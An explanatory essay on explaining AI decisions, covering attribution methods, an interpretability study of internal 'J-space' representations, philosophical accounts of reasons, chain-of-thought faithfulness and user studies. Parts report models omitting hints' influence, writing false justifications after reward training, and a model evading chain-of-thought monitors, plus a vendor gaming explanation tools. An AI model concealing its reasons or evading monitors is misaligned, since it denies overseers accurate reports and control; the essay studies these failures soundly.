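It is harder to tell when a simplified explanation fails. Physicists know at which pressures the ideal gas law stops working, but people using LIME often don't know how far from April's case its explanation still holds. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution method, can name different entries as the most important for the same decision, and that some of these tools can be deliberately fooled. A vendor might build a system that detects LIME's artificial copies and scores them by an unbiased rule, while scoring real applicants by a biased one.

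An explaining model can mislead even when it agrees with the original on every decision. Suppose a different hiring system counts the certificate only for applicants without a career gap. April still has six years' experience. The table compares this system's scores with those of the weighted sum that fits best when all four versions count equally.

| Version of April's application | Actual score | Weighted sum |
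|---|---|---|
| No certificate, one gap (as submitted) | 1.9 | 1.65 |
| Certificate, one gap | 1.9 | 2.15 |
| No certificate, no gap | 2.4 | 2.65 |
| Certificate, no gap | 3.4 | 3.15 |

Both columns reach 3.0 only in the last row, so the two models agree on every recommendation. But the weighted sum adds half a point for the certificate, which would add nothing to April's score because she has a gap. She could spend a year earning it and still score 1.9. Giving the closer versions more weight reduces the error but does not remove it.

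Fleisher's reply therefore refutes the claim that such methods cannot give understanding, but it does not show that any particular explanation does. That requires checking the explanation against the original system on the changes that matter to the person who receives it. AI researchers can do this more easily than biologists, who can't rerun evolution. Adding the certificate to April's file and scoring it again would expose the error at once. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations for a related reason. They think the similarity between explaining models and scientific models is grounds for doubt.

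### Inside a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for causes inside the network. They find a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent something, change it while the network runs, and see whether the output changes as expected. This applies Woodward's test to the network's parts. In a hiring network, they might find a pattern that appears whenever an applicant has a career gap, suppress it while the network processes April's file, and check whether her score rises by half a point.

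Most recent work concerns large language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and power agents like the Secretary Agent. Some researchers draw attribution graphs, a kind of circuit diagram showing which internal features led to one output. Others study a single skill, such as how a model keeps track of its position in a line of text. Work on this skill from October 2025 found internal features that respond to particular positions, like the cells in a mouse's brain that respond to particular places.

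In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a broader study of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, identifies internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much a tiny change to each number in an earlier layer would change each number in the model's final layer. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand texts so that the result reflected the model's general tendencies rather than one context. This gives a direction in the model's internal activity for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is their name for the activity that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

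One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, and the answer became 6. They ran the same kind of test on 50 questions that each had one unstated step. The swap made the expected new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

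Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the unstated step, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. For 90 questions, they built a second representation of the unstated step without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that hint at the same thing in different ways. The J-space accounted for only around 10–15% of the variation in this representation. Yet swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest while holding the J-space part fixed, the answer changed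 as expected in only 6% of cases.

The same direction can serve several tasks. When researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries but poorly for number words. Swaps failed most often where the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may have been using a representation that the lens misses.

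### How much this explains

Much of what a language model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They found a similar pattern with the model's position in a line. While the model was only continuing a text, the lens showed no sign of the character count, and changing the count in the J-space did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

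Suppressing the strongest J-space activity had equally uneven effects. The heaviest suppression cut accuracy to near zero on questions with an unstated step, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text is positive or negative. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

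The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, so this explanation leaves out most of that activity. The figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the J-space explains, because a small signal can decide an answer, as "spider" did. The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name, produces little readable output in roughly the first third of the layers, and sometimes returns words that the researchers can't make sense of. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the model connects the three.

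*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, finds the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. His group reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The group's attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the experimenters made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results do not show that Qwen reasons through the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy.

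Nanda also distinguishes finding the *variables* a model stores from finding the *algorithm* that computes them, and says the lens mostly finds variables. In the mechanists' terms, it identifies some of the parts but reveals little about what produces them or how they work together. He expects the lens to give many false alarms and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

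Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the brain, a shared store that broadcasts information to many specialised modules. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, writing with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. They accept that the J-space has a broad influence on later computation, but argue that a language model may consist of many overlapping circuits rather than separate modules, in which case it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. The swap is evidence that "spider" helped to cause the answer "8" whether or not the model has a global workspace.

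The lens might offer useful leads on the Secretary Agent's behaviour. When Claude read suspicious search results, for example, the lens found signs that the model had registered them as a *prompt injection*, text planted to hijack an AI system. If the agent forwarded a manuscript to an impostor, an investigator could look for similar signs in its processing of the impostor's email. The refusals to students may be harder to trace. Gurnee and colleagues warn that behaviour that training has made routine may not engage the J-space, and refusing late requests could well be routine for an agent that manages a calendar.

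## Explaining AI behaviour by reasons, goals and the system's own account

People explain each other's behaviour by what they believe, want and treat as reasons, and they readily explain machines the same way. Investigators did this when they described what a group of AI agents seemed to be trying to achieve in an attack in July 2026. If a research leader wants to know why her Secretary Agent refused a student, "It thought the slot was full and was trying to avoid a clash" would probably satisfy her, and she may have no use for a list of the system's internal features. Philosophers disagree about what has to be true of a system for such an explanation to be a good one.

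### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's theory, which Zerilli (2022) applies to AI in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The *design stance* ignores the materials and relies on how the parts are supposed to work, as with a diagram of a chainsaw. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly.

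Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position can rank its twenty or thirty legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top four or so. Predicting its move from millions of lines of code would take far longer, and predicting it from the flow of electrons would take even longer.

Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. So someone who takes the intentional stance towards the hiring system claims that treating it as a rational agent predicts many of its outputs with less effort than studying its code would. She assumes that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and aims, so her predictions may fail if it has a bug. She does not have to claim that the system is conscious, or that an engineer could find its beliefs stored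 inside it. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought that beliefs were real states underlying behaviour, so an explanation in terms of beliefs could predict perfectly and still be false.

Different beliefs and aims can fit the same behaviour. "It wants to avoid clashes" fits the Secretary Agent's refusals, but so does "it ranks students below journalists". The research leader can test the two explanations by having a student ask for a slot early and a journalist ask for it late. If the agent gives the student the slot, the first explanation is better. She can run this test without looking inside the agent, but the same situation may not arise in a week of ordinary correspondence.

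### Zerilli's argument

Zerilli uses Dennett's theory to defend the simplified explanations that critics call rationalisations. His question is what a person needs in order to judge whether an automated decision was justified, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People judge human decisions by short statements of what the decision-makers believed and wanted. If a council bans tall buildings, residents ask which considerations weighed with its members, and nobody scans the members' brains.
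2. These statements work because they are brief enough to understand and because they allow predictions. If the stated factors also predict what the council does in other cases, that is evidence that they really were at work.
3. Explanations of an AI system's outputs can have both features.
4. So, where such a system takes over a human's job, an explanation of this kind is often enough to judge its decisions, even if it does not describe the system's workings.

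Zerilli illustrates the third step with a neural network that assigns risk scores to prisoners who are up for parole. The facts it receives, such as a prisoner's age and past offences, and the generalisations it learned in training together play the role of its beliefs. Suppose, crudely, that it has learned to treat prisoners over 21 as high-risk if their offence rates above 8 on a scale of seriousness. We can then easily predict that it will score a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with an offence rated 7 as low-risk. Real systems can be almost this simple to predict. Researchers could predict the scores of one American risk tool, which used 137 variables, from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions. The network's only desire is to assign risk scores. Zerilli admits that this is rather trivial, but says that it still helps to structure people's expectations.

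The wolf classifier shows what Zerilli means by judging a decision. "Snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow in it" explains the output by something like a belief. It also shows that the classification was unjustified, because snow is not a property of wolves. Zerilli claims that such explanations give someone who already knows the subject what she needs to assess a decision, not that they make the decision look good.

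Rudin and others object that these explanations are unfaithful to how the system computes its outputs. Zerilli replies that an explanation can be highly idealised and still track behaviour, much as Fleisher says of scientific models. But he concedes that an explanation that tracks behaviour can mislead. Suppose a risk model does not use race but does use criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well even though the model never received race as an input.

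The objection is strongest if "tracking" means agreeing with the system on the cases that happen to turn up. The weighted sum in the last section passed that test and was still wrong about April's certificate. Changing one entry at a time exposes such errors, and changing only a prisoner's recorded race would expose the error about the risk model. Zerilli requires predictions to hold for new inputs. If those include deliberately altered files, his condition comes close to Woodward's test for causes, and an explanation that meets it seems good enough for most people who want to contest a decision.

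Zerilli lists some exceptions himself. Engineers need to know how a system works to repair a malfunction. In other cases, people know the system's reason but not what to make of it. In one model's data, pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. A reviewer who didn't know about the treatment could not have judged a recommendation based on that correlation.

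Two of his assumptions look weaker. He says that an explanation should predict a system's decisions at least as well as human explanations predict human decisions, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well human explanations do this. He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, which is reasonable for a network that scores prisoners but riskier for an agent built on a large language model.

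### Motivating and normative reasons

Even a perfect account of why a decision was made may not show that it was right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their case on a distinction from the philosophy of action between a *motivating reason*, the consideration that moved someone to act, and a *normative reason*, a consideration that really counts in favour of the action. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and knows that the transfusion service will test for it. This explains why he donated but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

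Babic and colleagues think that tools like LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. They disagree directly with Zerilli, who treats LIME's finding about the snow as a very pure case of explanation by beliefs. They think the tools don't provide normative reasons either, because fitting a simple model to a complicated one is a technical process that does not reliably track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues propose asking for *justifiability* instead, meaning an acceptable ethical justification for how the expected benefits and harms of using the system are distributed among people. People have to supply this justification by moral reasoning, and it can appeal to the procedure, the outcomes or both.

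They imagine a queue of 100 patients for scarce kidneys. An algorithm gives the first 50 places to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health and the rest to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. A full account of the calculation could show him exactly how he was given that place, but the queue would still be very hard to justify. They say someone could at least try to defend the procedure if a fair lottery had produced the same order, although they doubt that a lottery is normally the right way to allocate organs.

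Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't investigate her actual motives, but they add in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. That is a large exception for AI systems, because a common complaint is that they took into account something they should not have. One of the paper's own examples also depends on causes. A hospital whose rule is to treat the sickest flu patients first turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. On the paper's account, the rule may still be justified if the white patients are in fact sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true requires learning why the hospital turned these patients away, so justification sometimes depends on explanation.

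Both the hiring manager and the ranking system contributed to April's rejection. The manager's motivating reason may be simply that she ranked tenth, which is a good reason only if the ranking reflects suitability for the job. The system applied the invented rule from the last section, which took off half a point for her career gap. If the law requires the certificate for this job, the company has a normative reason to reject her, whatever factors the system used. If she took the time off to look after a baby, the half-point deduction is hard to defend, but she would have missed the threshold even without it. Her rejection could therefore be justifiable even though the system counted something against her that it should have ignored.

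The half point could decide April's next application. If she applied again with the certificate and nothing else changed, only the gap would keep her out. A company that had checked only whether her first rejection was defensible would have missed this problem.

### What a model writes before it answers

A language model can also give an account of itself. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, this text can help to cause the answer, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. But the text is not necessarily a record of the computation. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* reports a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University, in which a person solves a problem at a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds and can write only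 one word before each loss. The words guide her to the solution, but they don't describe the thinking she did in between.

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). It is unfaithful if it includes reasoning that played no part in the prediction or leaves out something that did. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factors in the prompt that the chain of thought presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the text implies. This test applies Zerilli's tracking condition to the model's own explanation. If the text names April's missing certificate as decisive, for example, adding the certificate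 should change the result.

The best-known experiments plant a cause and check whether the model's text mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When the researchers then trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time and often wrote false justifications for their choices.

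In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as the user's own opinion or a visual pattern in the answers. Across 41,832 runs, models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The figures also depend on the classification method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

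Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A keyword count cannot establish suppression, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters in practice, since someone like April would probably see only the final answer.

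A model's failure to mention a hint is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Likewise, if a colleague steers someone towards an answer, that person may work out good reasons for it and then hold it for those reasons.

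Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models, asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", argued coherently for "yes" both times, perhaps because of a general bias towards that answer. This happened at rates of up to 13% in some models in commercial use, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first. These rates are far lower than those in the hint experiments, but the two tests measure different things. The hint experiments count only answers that a known influence has changed, while the paired questions catch a bias only when it produces a contradiction.

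A third design removes one written step at a time and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. This design measures whether the model uses the text, but a step it does not need may still be an accurate description. The result still fits other researchers' finding, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

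If that is right, April's case is one of the less promising ones. A language model can probably rank a short application without writing anything down first, so its written reasons may have little to do with the rank. The Secretary Agent may need written steps to fit a dozen meetings into a week, so those steps could be more informative. But they could give the actual reason for every refusal ("the slot is full") and never mention that most of the people refused were students. If the research leader asks on Friday why so few students got appointments, the agent will write a new text based on its records and her question. That text may analyse the week well, but it is not a memory of what drove the refusals.

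### What the developers reported in 2026

Developers also rely on chains of thought to catch misconduct. The text can be useful for this without being fully faithful, as long as it contains enough signs of misconduct for a monitor, often another AI model, to notice. Researchers call this property *monitorability*.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. It treated this as reassuring because a model that cannot easily control its reasoning text should be less able to hide anything there.

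OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, was less likely to include incriminating information in it, and evaded monitors in some tests. According to OpenAI, these findings came largely from tests in which its staff had instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall, and that it had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The overview still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

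Later work reached similar conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. It called these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. In December, the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests.

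A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and building models whose reasoning nobody can read.

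A readable chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. Exame describes a British test in which one model checked another's conduct and missed more violations when it saw both the full reasoning and the record of actions than when it saw only the actions. In other tests, the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. A monitor therefore has to check the stated reasons against the actions.

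### Confabulation

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, point out that humans *confabulate*, which means they explain their choices plausibly after the fact, without meaning to mislead, because they have no conscious access to the processes that produced those choices. A manager who says that April "wasn't quite the right fit" may sincerely believe it and be wrong about what put him off.

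The fact that people confabulate does not settle whether it is a double standard to ask more of a machine, though some people conclude that it is. The discussion of reliability below returns to this question. Chater and Myers note that people cope with confabulation because they don't take each other's justifications at face value. They ask what someone would have done in a different case, point out that he said the opposite yesterday, and watch whether his answers stay consistent over time. Chater and Myers recommend questioning AI systems in the same way. They also acknowledge that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable, and that it is safer to guess at another person's reasons than at a language model's because people share a cognitive architecture and a history.

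The comparison is therefore a reason to test people's accounts more often, not to accept a model's account untested. Both can be tested by checking whether the stated reasons predict the decision when the facts change, but this is much easier to do with a machine. The vendor can rerun April's application a thousand times, with and without the career gap, and compare the results with the reasons the system gave. A manager would notice if he received the same file twice, so the company would have to check his account indirectly, for example by asking him to write down his criteria before he sees the applications and comparing them with the people he goes on to interview.

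## How to test whether a person understands an AI system

The hiring manager may say that he understands the ranking system, and sincerely believe it. An examiner can check by giving him tasks that someone who understood the system could do. Researchers mostly use five kinds of test:

- *Predicting an output.* The manager sees new applications and says whether the system will recommend an interview. Researchers often call this simulating the model.
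- *Predicting a change.* He sees April's application and its result, and says what the system would do if she had the certificate.
- *Spotting a wrong output.* He looks through a batch of rankings and picks out the ones he should not follow.
- *Locating a fault.* An engineer secretly makes the software lose every applicant's degree on upload, and the manager has to work out why good people rank low.
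- *Rating one's own understanding.* He says, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well he understands the system.

The first two tests are similar, but a person can pass one and fail the other. The recruitment consultant has noticed that rowers tend to get interviews, so he will do fairly well on new applications from the usual pile. But he will wrongly expect April's score to rise if the examiner adds rowing to her file. The examiner has to alter the files to learn whether someone has found the causes of an output.

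Fault tests can mislead in a similar way, because people who can fix a problem cannot always explain it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested the two abilities separately when they introduced LIME, asking some participants to find out why a classifier was failing and others to improve a classifier.

### What a score of 93% means

Suppose the hiring system rejects 90 of every 100 applicants. Someone who knows nothing else about it can say "reject" every time and be right 90% of the time. If the manager scores 93%, he has closed only part of the distance between that baseline and perfection:

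(93 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90) = 0.3

If the system rejected only half of the applicants, the baseline would be 50%, and the same 93% would give (93 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.86.

The corrected score can still mislead. Suppose the manager got his 93% by predicting all 90 rejections and 3 of the 10 invitations. A colleague predicts 8 of the 10 invitations but wrongly expects the system to invite 12 of the other 90 applicants. She is right about 86 people (8 + 78), fewer than if she had always said "reject", so her corrected score is −0.4. But she is much better than the manager at recognising the people the system invites.

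One solution is to score the two groups separately and average the results. The manager gets 100% of the rejections and 30% of the invitations right, an average of 65%. His colleague gets about 87% and 80%, an average of about 83%. Always saying "reject" scores only 50%. Which score is better depends on the purpose of the test. A consultant who wants to know where to send his clients cares about the invitations, and he can learn little about those from a raw percentage.

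### How well people rate their own understanding

Asking people how well they understand something is the cheapest test. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil examined it in 2002, in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes step by step. Their participants:

1. learned from examples what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a 7-point scale;
2. rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener;
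3. wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work;
4. answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation;
5. rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence alone doesn't explain it. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also say that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of mechanisms.

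One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A research leader who uses her Secretary Agent every day could confuse the two and rate her understanding of it highly because she knows what to type. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI. It predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get, which is plausible but not an established finding.

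An examiner can make self-ratings more realistic by having the manager write out how the system arrives at a rank before he rates himself. But a more modest rating doesn't show that he understands the system, because everything he wrote could still be wrong.

### A clear model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common expectation that people who can see how a model works will also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and each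 typical apartment had the same predicted price whichever version of the model participants saw.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even on typical apartments, where people would have done better on average by accepting them.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it factored in the number of bathrooms but not the odd layout. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to normal American levels, gave the same result.

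The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, with 800 people, but only among those who received no warning. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that all the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. A fairly simple warning may therefore prevent the problem, and the experiments do not show that transparency always makes people worse at catching mistakes. They also tested only laypeople and one simple kind of model. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price to compare with people's answers.

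The experiments show that a presentation that improves one ability can leave another unchanged or make it worse, so testing only the first is risky. Because they compared groups, they don't show that the individuals who predicted the model best were the worst at catching its errors.

### Predicting a language model's answers

A language model can write an explanation of its answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase test of whether such an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers. In the first phase, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered one. In the second, the predictor also sees the explanation. Any improvement in the accuracy of the predictions measures how much the explanation helped.

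Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with 28 people and GPT-4. They altered yes-or-no questions in seven ways, for example by changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. They told participants to predict the model's answer, whatever they thought the right answer was. With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.

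By the earlier calculation, the explanations closed about 5% of the gap between the first score and a perfect one. With so few people and questions, that gain could be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results with people support this only weakly and show the rise in confidence much more clearly.

The results also varied widely by kind of question. When the new question reversed an assumption in the old one, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because many people expected the model to repeat its first answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous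 jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The results of this kind of test also depend on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations made a model's news summaries easier to predict on altered inputs, but were much less useful for its medical suggestions. The paper suggests that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. That seems sensible, since an explanation of what a model left out of one summary gives some indication of what it will leave out of the next, whereas its reasons for recommending one drug may reveal little about whether it would recommend another.

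Human tests are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a second AI model as the predictor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains two models to predict a third model's outputs, one with explanations and one without, and uses the difference in their scores to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. Earlier research found that such scores correlate with people's judgements of usefulness.

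Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution about using AI judges in place of people. In their study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two AI judges, 30 for the weaker and 2 for the human participants. The comparison is rough because the judges were also given explanations from two other models. But even on the questions that people answered, an AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

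AI predictors do not always benefit from explanations either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported that two Qwen models' ordinary explanations of themselves did not help five AI predictors. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. When an explanation does improve an AI predictor's performance, this shows that it contains usable information, but not that April or the manager could use it.

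### Knowing when a language model is right

Most people who use a language model need to know when to rely on it, but don't need to know exactly what it will write. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use very little evidence to judge where a model will perform well. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

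People did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions. When they did, they tended to generalise as they would about a person, and wrong answers changed their estimates more than right ones. A language model's performance can differ greatly from these expectations. For example, one Llama 2 model correctly tracked the players who swapped positions in a puzzle about a soccer match, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

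This means a more capable model can serve people worse. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably give it single-variable ones too, and it will get them wrong.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They trained a small language model, BERT, to imitate their respondents' beliefs, and scored how well these beliefs matched each model's actual performance. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence. However, the difference at 99% was tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the beliefs were BERT's estimates. The calculus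 example is a better reason than this ranking to take the problem seriously. People's expectations may also have changed since the study, because they have had much more experience with language models.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that language models' answers were correct. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. On the whole, participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

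The study's design may partly explain this first result. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50–63% correctly. A participant who expected higher accuracy may have had a reasonable idea of how the models usually perform.

The second result is how often participants had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw the models' normal explanations scored 59–60%, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75–78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, and little of it reached participants.

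Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did respond sensibly when the text included "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, they found that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because a person can know that the model might be wrong without knowing the right answer.

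*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing *which* of its answers are wrong. A hiring manager could know from an audit that one ranking in ten is faulty but not whether April's is among them. Even the models' own signals typically rank a correct answer above an incorrect one only 70–85% of the time on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce this to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

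### Chatbots and agents

Millions of people now write the instructions for their own chatbots, which requires predicting a general pattern of behaviour from a few sentences. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict traits such as its empathy, toxicity and tendency to flatter. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Some participants saw a display of the chatbot's predicted traits before chatting with it. The display increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their instructions.

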